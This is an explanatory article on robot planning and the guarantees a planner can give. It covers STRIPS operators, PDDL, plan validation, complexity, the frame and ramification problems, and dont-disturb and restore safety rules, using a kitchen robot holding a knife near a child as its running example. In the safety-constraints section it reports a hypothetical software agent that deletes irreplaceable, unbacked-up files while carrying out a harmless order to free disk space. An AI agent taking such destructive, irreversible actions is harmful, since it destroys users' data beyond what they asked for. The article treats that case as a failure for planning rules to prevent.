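# From STRIPS Operators and Reinforcement-Learning Options to Language-Model Skill Planners: What Robot Planners Could Guarantee

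## Robot skills, plans and the guarantees a planner can give

Robot planning is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence that deals with choosing what a robot should do and in what order. A home or factory robot usually has a set of skills, which are routines it can run as one unit, such as picking up a cup or driving to a door. Engineers may have programmed a skill by hand, or the robot may have learned it from demonstrations or by trial and error. A planner is the program that decides which skill runs next. Planners differ in how they make that decision and in how much anyone can know about it before the robot moves.

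### Two layers

The division between skills and a planner goes back to the first mobile robots under computer control. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that drove between rooms and pushed simple objects. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports, which describe a system of five levels. The lowest level was the vehicle and its radio link. The second consisted of small commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of preprogrammed packages of these commands, such as PUSH and GO TO, which included some error correction. These packages were Shakey's skills. A planner named STRIPS arranged them into a sequence to solve a given task, and an executive program named PLANEX ran the sequence and monitored it.

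The arrangement is much the same fifty-odd years later, but both layers now use neural networks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. Its upper network observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress on tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Its lower network is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a language command into robot movements. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the upper network can direct any VLA model to carry out the movements, so a robot builder can replace the lower network and keep the upper one.

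Either layer can fail while the other works. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) tested simulated robots on picking up a radio, pressing its button and putting it back. The baseline system kept no record of earlier steps, and it went straight from picking up the radio to putting it down. A second system, which kept a running written summary of what it had done, correctly chose the button press as the next step. The press still succeeded in only 10 percent of trials, because finding the button, lining up the gripper and pushing hard enough depend on the lower layer.

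Shakey's programmers had a related problem. A roll could end because the robot had arrived or because it had bumped into something, so they could not write the program that ordered the roll as if the robot always arrived.

### The knife and the drawer

Suppose that a kitchen robot is holding a knife and someone tells it: "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The example comes from Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, who use it to introduce a benchmark of robot tasks with dangers in them. The robot has six skills: MoveTo, PickUp, PlaceOn, Open, PlaceIn and Close. Two of the plans open to it are:

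- MoveTo(table), PlaceOn(knife, table)
- MoveTo(table), Open(drawer), PlaceIn(knife, drawer), Close(drawer)

The table plan and the drawer plan both carry out the instruction, but only the table plan leaves the knife within the child's reach. A filter that screens instructions would let this one through, because its wording is harmless and the danger comes from the choice of actions.

We need four terms to describe that choice exactly. A state describes the situation using the facts the planner uses, which here are where the robot is, where the knife is, whether the drawer is open and whether a child is near the table. A goal is a condition that only some states satisfy. Here the goal is that the knife has left the gripper and is lying somewhere, so putting it on the table or in the drawer would satisfy the goal. A model of actions specifies, for each skill, the states in which the robot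 can run it and the state that results. A plan is a sequence of skills, each with the objects it applies to.

Let *s* be a state, *a* a skill applied to particular objects, and *M* the model of actions. *M(s, a)* is the state that follows when *a* runs in *s*, and is undefined if *a* cannot run in *s*. Starting from the initial state *s₀*, a plan *a₁, …, aₙ* produces the states *sᵢ = M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)*. The plan solves the problem if all of these states are defined and the last one satisfies the goal. The drawer plan produces the following states.

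| After | Robot | Knife | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | elsewhere in the kitchen | in the gripper | closed |
| MoveTo(table) | at the table | in the gripper | closed |
| Open(drawer) | at the table | in the gripper | open |
| PlaceIn(knife, drawer) | at the table | in the drawer | open |
| Close(drawer) | at the table | in the drawer | closed |

The number of states in a planning problem grows quickly with the number of facts. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes a household with a person, a set of keys and a door, where three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 states, few enough to draw on one page. Twenty such facts give more than a million. Planners therefore work from a compact description of what each skill needs and changes, which researchers call an operator, instead of a list of every state.

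"Model" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An action model describes what a robot's skills do. A language model is a neural network trained on text, and it can propose a sensible next skill even if nobody has written an action model for the robot.

### Six guarantees

Before trusting a robot with the knife, its owner might want assurance on six points:

1. Every step is executable when its turn comes.
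2. The plan reaches the goal.
3. No state on the way breaks a stated rule.
4. If no acceptable plan exists, the planner says so.
5. If execution departs from the plan, the system detects it.
6. Someone other than the planner can check the plan.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a study of plans written by language models, gives the textbook definitions of guarantees 1 and 2. A plan is executable if the preconditions of each action (the facts that must hold before it runs) are true in the state that the earlier actions produce. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. Without Open(drawer), the drawer plan is not executable, because the robot would be trying to put a knife into a closed drawer. A plan in which the robot goes to the table, opens the drawer and closes it again is executable but not valid, because the robot is still holding the knife at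 the end.

Guarantee 3 separates the table plan from the drawer plan, which the first two guarantees do not. It depends on someone having stated the rule, for example that the knife must never lie loose on a surface near a child. The words "on the way" matter because a plan can break this rule and still end safely. A robot with one gripper might put the knife on the table to free its hand, open the drawer, then pick the knife up again and put it away. This plan ends in the same state as the drawer plan, so it would pass a check of the final state alone, although the knife lay next to the child for some seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a plan therefore counts as safe only if it reaches the goal and no action in it triggers a danger at the moment it runs.

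If the drawer is locked and the child is standing at the only table, no acceptable plan exists. The planner should report this, so that the robot keeps hold of the knife and asks for help. A planner is sound if every plan it returns works, provided that its model is true, and complete if it finds a plan whenever its model allows one. A complete planner that always finishes its search provides guarantee 4, because it fails to return a plan only when there is none. Aiello and Georgievski explain that such a procedure exists for classical planning problems, which have a finite number of states. For problems with infinitely many states, a search may run forever when there is no solution. Time limits weaken the guarantee in practice, because a planner that stops after ten minutes without a plan has not shown that none exists.

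Guarantee 5 concerns the plan's execution, during which the knife may slip from the gripper or the drawer may jam halfway. On Shakey, PLANEX handled such failures. In the real-robot trials by Xu and colleagues, the baseline system could stay stuck after a failed grasp until its time ran out, whereas the system with the written summary could record that it had not secured the object, reopen the gripper and try again. This recovery is impressive because it wasn't programmed, but that also means nobody can guarantee it will happen again.

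The usual tool for guarantee 6 is a plan validator, a program that checks a plan against the model of actions. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system that corrects its own symbolic descriptions, uses a standard validator for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the language most planning researchers use to write their problems. The validator goes through the plan step by step and checks that the preconditions hold, that every object exists and has the right type, and that the goal is true at the end. If a check fails, it reports the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet parts of the goal. For the drawer plan without Open(drawer), it would report that PlaceIn fails because the drawer is closed. A validator works equally well on plans from language models, people and search algorithms, so a plan can have guarantee 6 even when its planner offers none of the others.

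Validators are small compared with planners, and Wang and Abdulaziz's *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes some that researchers have proved correct. The paper also explains why guarantees 4 and 6 are hard to have together. Anyone can check a plan by replaying it, but a claim that no plan exists needs a separate proof, whose length in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The same is true of a claim that a plan is optimal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) presents planners that output a proof of optimality along with the plan, for a separate program to verify.

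### If the model is true

All six guarantees are conditional on the model of actions being true, which a planner cannot establish by planning. *DPOCL*, a 1994 paper on planning what to say in a conversation, points out that a sound algorithm does not guarantee successful plans, because any system that plans ahead assumes its model of action is useful. Fox and Long (2003) likewise note in *PDDL2.1* that a planner works with models of the world, not the physical world. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) argues that assuming a complete and correct model may be too strong for realistic settings, because writing one is laborious and error-prone.

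Aiello and Georgievski list further assumptions of classical planning, including that the planner has full knowledge of the initial state, that each action has exactly one possible outcome, and that nothing changes except through the robot's actions. The child in the kitchen can violate the first and the last. She may be behind the counter, out of the camera's view, or she may walk in from the next room just after the planner has chosen the table. In the second case, the table plan satisfies guarantees 1, 2 and 3 in a model where no child is near the table, but the knife still ends up within her reach. A validator would not help, because it would replay the plan against the same outdated facts. Guarantee 5 is the natural remedy, but only if the system keeps looking for the child and treats her arrival as a departure from the plan.

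A model can leave out transitions that are possible or include ones that are not. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) compares the transitions in a learned model with those in the true one. If every transition in the learned model also occurs in reality, every plan that works in the model works in reality, but the planner may miss some real solutions. If every real transition also occurs in the model, the planner misses no solutions, but some of its plans may fail. Guarantees 1, 2 and 3 need the first property. A report that no plan exists needs the second, because it is true of the kitchen only if the model includes everything the robot could do. If the model left out the high shelf, the planner would report that no plan exists even though the shelf was free. For a robot with a knife, this mistake is better than wrongly modelling the table as clear of children, because it leads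 to a request for help rather than a possible injury.

### Guarantees and success rates

Planners built on neural networks usually come with a different kind of evidence, the share of test tasks on which they succeed. This is a measurement that, unlike a guarantee, doesn't depend on a model of the world being accurate, but it covers only the cases tested. In the real-robot experiment by Xu and colleagues, the robot completed the first stage of a pick-and-place task in all 20 trials. A robot that fails at such a stage one time in ten would still get through 20 trials without a failure about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a perfect score over 20 trials doesn't rule out a 10 percent failure rate. Success rates also fall as plans get longer. If each of the four skills in the drawer plan works 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole plan works about 81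 percent of the time.

Measurement has the advantage of covering the whole robot, including the gripper and the camera, while a proof about a plan covers only what the model describes. The two therefore meet different needs, and a score on one of the six points should not be treated as the guarantee itself. For example, Google DeepMind introduced a safety benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2 that, as Parada describes it, covers the subject of guarantee 4. Among other things, it measures how well the upper network predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. A good result would be a reason to expect the right answer about the locked drawer in most kitchens like those in the test, whereas a complete planner with a true model would give the right answer in every kitchen that the model fits.

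### From 1970 to 2026

STRIPS dates from 1970 and 1971. PDDL followed in 1998, options in reinforcement learning in 1999, and PDDL's extension to time and numbers in 2003. Task and motion planning became a field around 2010, and in the same decade researchers began to learn preconditions and effects from robots' own skills. The first language-model skill planners, SayCan among them, appeared in 2022. RT-2, an early VLA policy, appeared in 2023, as did LLM+P, which brought back the classical planner and paired it with a language model. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA model on 10 November 2026.

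## How a STRIPS operator describes an action and how a plan is found

Before STRIPS, the robot group at the Stanford Research Institute planned with a theorem prover. Cordell Green's program QA3 searched for proofs in first-order logic, and he used it for planning by turning each task into a theorem. In his notation, every changeable fact had an extra term for the state in which it held. To get box B to place b, a user asked QA3 to prove that there is some state *s* in which B is at b. A constructive proof had to produce such a state, written as an expression such as "the result of pushing B from a to b, in the result of going to a, in the initial state". Reading this expression from the inside out gives the plan, which is to go to a and then push B from a to b.

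The trouble was the number of axioms. Green's system needed axioms for what a skill changes and more axioms for everything it leaves alone. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, give the example of a robot that drives from one place to another. One axiom states that the robot's position changes. Another has to state that the position of every object stays the same:

For all objects *o*, places *p*, *q* and *r*, and states *s*, if *o* is at *p* in *s*, then *o* is still at *p* in the state that follows when the robot drives from *q* to *r*.

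Without an axiom stating that driving does not move boxes, QA3 could not prove that a box was still in its place after the robot had driven past. A robot with 10 skills and 30 predicates, where each skill changes three predicates, would need 270 such axioms, one for each predicate that each skill leaves unchanged. If a plan depended on where a box was, QA3 also had to apply these axioms to carry the box's position through every step of the proof. Researchers call this the frame problem.

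Nilsson and Fikes answered it with a convention called the frame assumption, under which a skill's description names only the facts that the skill changes, and every other fact stays the same. QA3 still used logic to answer questions about a single state, such as whether a box is in a certain room, but an ordinary procedure calculated the next state by deleting some facts and adding others. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call this way of representing actions arguably the key technical contribution of the work.

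### The operator and the next state

An operator describes a skill to the planner. Nilsson and Fikes ask the reader to keep the two apart, because running the skill moves the robot, whereas applying the operator only changes the planner's model. An operator has a name with parameters, a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For the kitchen robot, an operator for putting an object *o* on a surface *f* might look like this:

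- Name: PlaceOn(o, f)
- Precondition: holding(o), robot-at(f)
- Delete list: holding(o)
- Add list: on(o, f), gripper-empty

Teaching slides from Linköping University (2022) treat a state as the set of facts that are true in it, which makes the rule for the next state short. If every precondition of action *a* is in the state *s*, then

M(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

and otherwise *M(s, a)* is undefined. Suppose the state is {holding(knife), robot-at(table), closed(drawer)}. PlaceOn(knife, table) removes the first fact and adds two, giving {robot-at(table), closed(drawer), on(knife, table), gripper-empty}. The drawer is still closed because the operator does not mention it.

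STRIPS must apply an operator's deletions before its additions. The operator for driving through a door, for example, deletes every fact of the form "the robot is in room X" and then adds a fact giving the robot's new room. In the opposite order, the deletion would also remove the new fact, leaving no record of which room the robot is in.

McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, showed that the same rule can be written as a single axiom in Green's kind of logic. The axiom describes a database of facts rather than the world itself. If an action's precondition holds, a fact is in the database afterwards exactly when either the action adds it, or it was there before and the action does not delete it. Because this axiom covers all facts, it replaces the hundreds of separate frame axioms.

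### Fetching a box from the next room

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through a small example. Door D1 joins rooms R1 and R2, and door D2 joins R2 and R3. The robot is in R1, and the only box, BOX1, is in R2. The goal, G0, is that some box is in R1. The planner has two operators.

| | GOTHRU(d, r1, r2) | PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2) |
|---|---|---|
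| Skill | Robot goes through door d from r1 to r2 | Robot pushes b through door d from r1 to r2 |
| Precondition | INROOM(ROBOT, r1), CONNECTS(d, r1, r2) | INROOM(b, r1), INROOM(ROBOT, r1), CONNECTS(d, r1, r2) |
| Delete list | INROOM(ROBOT, any room) | INROOM(ROBOT, any room), INROOM(b, any room) |
| Add list | INROOM(ROBOT, r2) | INROOM(ROBOT, r2), INROOM(b, r2) |

The initial model, M0, contains the facts INROOM(ROBOT, R1), INROOM(BOX1, R2), BOX(BOX1), CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) and CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3). It also contains a general rule that a door connecting one room to another connects them in the other direction too.

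1. It tries to prove G0 from M0 and fails, because the only box is in R2. The proof could continue if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1). PUSHTHRU can add that fact, so STRIPS selects PUSHTHRU(BOX1, d, r1, R1), leaving the door and the starting room open.
2. The precondition of this action becomes a subgoal, G1: INROOM(BOX1, r1), INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, R1). With r1 = R2 and d = D1, only INROOM(ROBOT, R2) is missing from M0. GOTHRU(d, r1, R2) can add it.
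3. The precondition of GOTHRU becomes the subgoal G2: INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, R2). It follows from M0 with r1 = R1 and d = D1. STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), which produces the model M1.
4. G1 now follows from M1, so STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) and obtains M2.
5. G0 follows from M2, and the search ends.

The models differ only in the two INROOM facts. The facts about doors and boxes, and the general rule, carry over unchanged from M0.

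| Model | Robot's room | Box's room | Goal that follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | G2 |
| M1 | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | G1 |
| M2 | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) | G0 |

The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). Fikes and colleagues then stored it in a format called a triangle table for use during execution. The search did not involve room R3 or door D2, because STRIPS only considered actions that would supply a missing condition.

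### Search in STRIPS and in later planners

This search method, called means-ends analysis, came from the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The planner compares the current state with the goal, picks an operator that would reduce the difference, and treats that operator's precondition as a new goal. In STRIPS, the difference is whatever a failed proof would have needed to continue.

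Often several operators would help. In step 2 above, PUSHTHRU would also have put the robot in R2, since the robot goes through the door with whatever it pushes. STRIPS therefore builds a tree in which each node holds a model and a list of goals still to achieve, and a scoring function picks the node to work on next. When it looks for helpful operators, it checks only their add lists. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that this makes the choice a heuristic, because an operator that supplies one fact may delete another that the proof depended on. For example, if the goal is for the knife to be in the drawer and the drawer to be closed, and the drawer starts closed, the robot has to open it to put the knife in. STRIPS can recover because it tests the whole goal again after each change, so a poor choice wastes time but does not produce a wrong plan.

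Most later planners dropped the theorem prover. Forward planners, such as Fast Downward, start from the initial state and try executable actions, guided by an estimate of how far each resulting state is from the goal. One common estimate is the length of a plan for an easier version of the problem, in which all the delete lists are empty. The planner can find such a plan quickly because facts never stop being true. Regression planners work backward from the goal, calculating at each step what must have held before the last action. Other planners encode whether a plan of at most *n* steps exists as a formula of propositional logic and pass it to a general-purpose solver. All these planners can work from the same operators.

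PDDL gave these planners a common input format. In the formal definition by Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, a PDDL domain declares the types of object, the predicates, any constants and the actions. A problem refers to a domain and adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain can thus serve for every task in the same kitchen. PlaceOn looks like this in PDDL, where the negated fact in the effect takes the place of the delete list:

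```
(:action PlaceOn
  :parameters (?o - item ?f - surface)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (robot-at ?f))
  :effect (and (on ?o ?f) (gripper-empty)
               (not (holding ?o))))
```

The types after the dashes prevent a kind of mistake that is easy to make. The 1972 precondition of PUSHTHRU does not require *b* to be a box, so PUSHTHRU(ROBOT, D1, R1, R2), in which the robot pushes itself through the door, is executable in M0. Declaring *b* as a box would rule out that action.

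Basic PDDL also makes a closed-world assumption, which means that any fact missing from the initial state counts as false. For the robot with the knife, the choice of predicate then matters a good deal. If the domain has a predicate child-near(table) and the camera misses the child, the fact is absent and the planner proceeds as if no child were there. If the domain instead has clear-of-children(table), which the perception system must positively confirm, the same missed detection makes the table unavailable. Logically the two predicates are opposites and either would do, but only the second errs on the side of caution. (Later versions of PDDL can also state constraints on the whole course of a plan.)

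### Why the plan works if the model is true

A plan from STRIPS has guarantees 1 and 2 within the model by construction. STRIPS applies an operator only after proving its precondition, so every step is executable when its turn comes, and it stops only after proving the goal. The remaining question is whether the plan also works in the world that the model describes. The argument that it does is an induction over the steps of the plan:

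- At the start, everything in the model is true of the world, by assumption.
- Suppose this holds after *i* steps. The precondition of the next operator follows from the model, so it is true of the world, and the skill can run. Afterwards the facts on the add list are true, because the skill has made them true. The facts that the operator does not mention are still true, by the frame assumption. The facts that have stopped being true are gone from the model, because they were on the delete list. So everything in the new model is true of the world after *i* + 1 steps.

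By the last step, the model contains or implies the goal, so the goal is true in the world. The drawer plan therefore works if its four operators are accurate.

The original STRIPS did not quite meet the conditions of this argument. Its models could contain any sentence of first-order logic, and an operator could fail to delete a sentence that its action made false. For example, "everything in R2 is a box" is true in M0, where BOX1 is the only thing in R2. GOTHRU deletes sentences that give the robot's room, but this one does not mention the robot, so it stays in the model when the robot drives into R2. From M1, STRIPS could then prove that the robot is a box. McCarthy credits Vladimir Lifschitz with pointing out this type of defect, in which adding a true sentence to a working system can lead to a contradiction after the next action. Fikes and Nilsson later described their solution to the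 frame problem as "vague and flawed" and credited Lifschitz with making it precise.

In 1987 Lifschitz stated a condition on operator descriptions under which STRIPS is sound. Abdulaziz and Lammich have since proved his theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In their version, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an operator is a sound description of a skill if the following hold in every state where its precondition is true:

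- The skill can run.
- Every simple fact that was true and is not on the delete list is still true afterwards.
- Every simple fact that was false and is not on the add list is still false afterwards.
- Everything on the add list is true afterwards.
- Everything on the delete list, unless it is also on the add list, is false afterwards.

The add list may contain only simple facts, which are predicates applied to objects, such as on(knife, table). *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) reports that Lifschitz allowed more complicated sentences in a model only if they are true in all states. The rule that doors work in both directions meets this condition, but "everything in R2 is a box" does not. The theorem states that if the initial model is true and every operator is sound in this sense, the robot can run any plan that STRIPS accepts, and the final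 model will be true.

Whoever writes the operators must make sure the theorem's five conditions hold. This is hard because the conditions compare the operator with the real skill in every state where the precondition is true, and a person can test only some of those states. The conditions also concern only the states before and after a skill. One limitation of STRIPS that Fikes and Nilsson list is that it treated actions as effectively instantaneous. Such a model has no state in which the knife is halfway to the table, so a rule about where the knife may be (guarantee 3) cannot cover its path through the air.

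### When the planner can report that no plan exists

Guarantee 4 requires more than sound operators. When the number of states is finite, a planner can in principle record each state it reaches and keep searching until it finds no new ones. The guarantee holds as long as the planner never discards a state that could still lead to the goal and never stops early.

In the 1970 design, STRIPS exited with failure when no node of the search tree was left to expand. But its theorem prover, QA3, stopped each proof attempt after a preset amount of effort, and heuristics chose which differences to pursue. STRIPS could therefore fail on a problem that had a solution.

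Bylander worked out what a full search can cost. He proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even when states are plain sets of facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though it may need exponential time. The proof has two halves:

- The problem is in PSPACE. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from state A to state B, a program can try every possible halfway state C, and ask the same question about A to C and C to B with half as many steps. With 20 facts, a plan that never visits a state twice may have up to 1,048,575 steps. Yet the halving goes only 20 levels deep, so the program needs to remember only a few dozen states at a time.
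- It is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander shows how to write each move of a computer with limited memory as a planning operator, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer reaches an accepting state. A planner that was fast on every input would thus solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

The problem often remains hard even with simpler operators. It is still PSPACE-complete if each operator has only two preconditions, neither negated, and two effects. If operators can add facts but never delete any, it is NP-complete, which is probably easier but still has no known fast algorithm. Bylander found fast algorithms only under severe restrictions, for example if operators have no preconditions, or if none of their preconditions are negated and each operator changes a single fact. PlaceOn, with two preconditions and three effects,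 fits neither case.

These results concern the worst case. Many domains have structure that makes them much easier, and Bylander mentions rearranging stacks of blocks, the best-known toy problem in planning, as an example. A robot can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, although finding the shortest way to rearrange them is hard. A kitchen with 20 facts is small enough to search completely on a laptop. With 100 facts there are about 10³⁰ states, so a planner that reports "no plan exists" must have found some reason that rules out most of them together.

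### Missing preconditions

In his foreword to *Readings in Planning*, edited by Allen, Hendler and Tate, Nilsson names two problems besides the frame problem. Both concern whether the operators describe actions correctly, and the guarantees are based on the assumption that they do.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that must be true for a skill to work. PlaceOn(knife, table) has two preconditions: the robot is holding the knife, and the robot is at the table. Even when both are true, the skill fails if dishes cover the whole table, if the arm cannot reach over a chair, if the knife has stuck to the gripper, or if someone has folded the table away. An engineer can add any of these as a precondition, but the robot must then establish one more fact before every plan that uses the skill, and the list is still incomplete. In these cases, Lifschitz's first condition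 fails because the stated precondition is true but the skill cannot run. Guarantee 1 then holds for the plan in the model but not in the real kitchen.

The example in Nilsson and Fikes's 1970 report shows how a plan can fail even though every written precondition is true. The robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS finds the plan goto(a, c), push(C, c, b), push(B, b, k). It first leaves C's destination open, then chooses b, which saves a step because the robot has to be at b to push B. But B is still at b when C arrives. The push operator has no precondition that the destination is free, so the second step fails if b has room for only one object.

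Logicians have dealt with incomplete lists by changing the rules of inference. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, uses circumscription, a form of reasoning that assumes exceptions are as few as the known facts allow. A robot reasoning this way would conclude that it can put the knife down unless it knows of something that prevents it. This is a sensible way to act on incomplete knowledge, but the conclusion can be wrong, and a plan that relies on it can fail if there is an obstacle the robot doesn't know about.

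### Missing effects

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. PlaceOn(knife, table) adds on(knife, table), but if a child is standing at the table, the knife is also within her reach. Suppose the model has a predicate within-reach(knife, child), which is false while the robot is holding the knife up. PlaceOn does not mention this predicate, so by the frame assumption it stays false. A planner with the rule "the knife is never within the child's reach" would accept the table plan, which would satisfy guarantee 3 in the model but violate it in the kitchen. The frame assumption saved Nilsson and Fikes from writing hundreds of axioms, but here it makes the model wrong about whether the child can reach the knife, because PlaceOn omits that effect.

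Adding within-reach(knife, child) to the add list of PlaceOn would be wrong too, because the knife is within reach only if the child is at that table. Nilsson and Fikes partly solved this by dividing predicates into primitive ones, such as an object's position, and derived ones, such as two objects being next to each other. Operators list changes only to the primitive facts. The model records which primitive facts each derived fact depends on, and when one of those is deleted, the derived fact is no longer valid. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* likewise restricts the frame assumption to primitive features and calculates the others from them. In the kitchen, the engineer would write a general rule that a knife on a surface is within reach of any child near that surface. The rule is true in all states, so it meets Lifschitz's condition, and the planner can draw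 the right conclusion after PlaceOn or any other action that moves the knife. This works for every indirect effect that someone has thought to write a rule for.

Even with a rule, an action's outcome may be unclear. Bylander gives the example of a rule that at least one of A, B and C is true. If only A is true and an action makes it false, the rule does not determine whether B or C becomes true. For example, the rule might be that the knife is in the gripper, on the table or on the floor. If the operator for opening the gripper only deletes "in the gripper", the knife could be on the table or on the floor. Bylander's formal model settles such cases with a fixed order of preference among facts, which gives a definite answer but might not match where the knife would actually land.

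An operator can also omit direct effects. In *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, Foo, Peppas and Zhang consider an action that adds its new facts without deleting the old ones, so that after a robot moves a block from another block to the table, the model has it in both places. They propose extracting general laws from operators and using those laws to fill in incomplete operators. Facts from an operator's add list and facts from its delete list should usually not be true together, so each such combination gives a candidate law. PlaceOn yields the candidate that an object is never both in the gripper and on a surface, which is roughly right. But the method also produces candidates that are wrong as general laws, such as that two particular blocks can never both have nothing on top of them, so someone who knows the domain has to choose among the candidates.

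If the engineer forgot to put holding(o) on the delete list of PlaceOn, the model would still list the robot as holding the knife after it had put the knife on the table. A planner could then follow PlaceOn(knife, table) with Open(drawer) and PlaceIn(knife, drawer), without picking the knife up again. A plan validator would accept this plan because it replays the plan with the same operators, but the robot would carry out PlaceIn with an empty gripper while the knife lay on the table.

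## Writing safety constraints into a planning problem and checking plans against them

When each skill has an operator, a planner can work out what an action would change before adding it to the plan, so it can obey rules that are not part of its goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994) showed how in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 percent. The order is harmless, as with the knife, but the agent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape.

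Weld and Etzioni considered more general approaches and found them too slow. With a utility function, which scores every state, a planner can weigh the order against the harm, but it may have to examine all plans to find the best one. An agent could also prove in a temporal logic that each action is harmless before running it, but such proofs are intractable in general. Weld and Etzioni instead chose two simple kinds of rule, dont-disturb and restore, which they offered as an illustration and not as the right definition of harm.

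### Dont-disturb

A dont-disturb rule names a condition *C* that the robot must not make false. Suppose that a plan produces the states *s₀, s₁, …, sₙ*. It satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if the following holds for every step *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution *θ* of objects for the variables in *C*:

If *Cθ* is true in *s₀*, then *Cθ* is true in *sⱼ*.

The rule for the files is dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)), where ∨ means "or". Anything that is a file at the start must remain a file or be on tape.

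Because the definition compares each state with the initial one, a dont-disturb rule forbids only new violations. If the rule is that a user's files must be unreadable to others, and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave that file as it is. It also means dont-disturb rules never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Given one rule against closing an open drawer and another against opening a closed one, the agent must leave the drawer as it is. These rules take priority over orders. If the agent is told to free disk space and can do so only by deleting files that are not backed up on tape, it must refuse.

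Before adding an action, the planner checks each of its effects *E* against each rule *C* by computing violation(*E*, *C*), the condition under which *E* would make *C* false. For example, if *E* makes P false and *C* is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q ("not Q"), because *C* then depends on Q alone. A result of "false" means that no conflict is possible, and "true" means that the effect always breaks the rule. Testing one action against one rule takes O(*ec*) time, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of facts in the rule (written in a standard form). Four effects and a rule with two facts need about eight comparisons.

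If any result is something other than "false", the planner has four possible repairs:

- **Disavow:** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the robot is not responsible for it, and the planner can add the action.
- **Confront:** If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can add the action along with a new subgoal, which is that the condition be false when the action runs.
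- **Evade:** The action is also harmless if violation(*E*, *C*) is false after it has run. The planner works out what must be true beforehand to ensure this and makes that a subgoal.
- **Refuse:** Otherwise, the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve what it needed the action for.

Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex, a file that is not on tape. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the test returns ¬written-to-tape(paper.tex). The agent cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because the delete command works unconditionally. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape before deleting it, or refuse to delete the file and free the space another way.

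The test takes little computation, but its effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up the search, but it may also force the planner to look much deeper for a safe plan or even search forever. Weld and Etzioni note that the test can be too cautious when the planner has not yet decided which objects an action applies to. The plans it finds are still safe, but the planner may miss a safe plan that exists, so it does not provide guarantee 4. Weld and Etzioni believed that correcting this would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

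### Restore

Under a restore rule, *C* may become false during the plan if it is true again at the end. The rule also gives way to the goal *G*. A plan satisfies restore(*C*) if the following holds for every substitution *θ*:

If *Cθ* is true in *s₀*, then either *Cθ* is true in *sₙ* or *G* implies that *Cθ* is false.

This kind of rule is why the drawer plan ends with Close(drawer), even though the robot has already reached its goal after PlaceIn(knife, drawer). The planner first finds a plan for the goal and then tests the plan's effects against the rule restore(closed(d)). Open(drawer) makes closed(drawer) false, although it was true at the start, so the planner adds closed(drawer) as another goal, which Close(drawer) achieves. If someone had ordered the robot to leave the drawer open, the order would have taken priority.

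Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that planning in two phases can miss a tidy plan. Suppose a robot needs flour and can either untie the bag or cut it open. The first phase ignores tidiness, so it may choose to cut the bag, which no later action can repair. If the planner reconsidered the first phase after every such failure, it might have to search through all the ways of reaching the goal. They had not met this problem in the cases they studied, and they point out that most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. They had no efficient rule for things that a task legitimately uses up, such as the eggs in an omelette, because finding the plan that uses the fewest may also require examining every plan.

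### The knife rule and the missing effect

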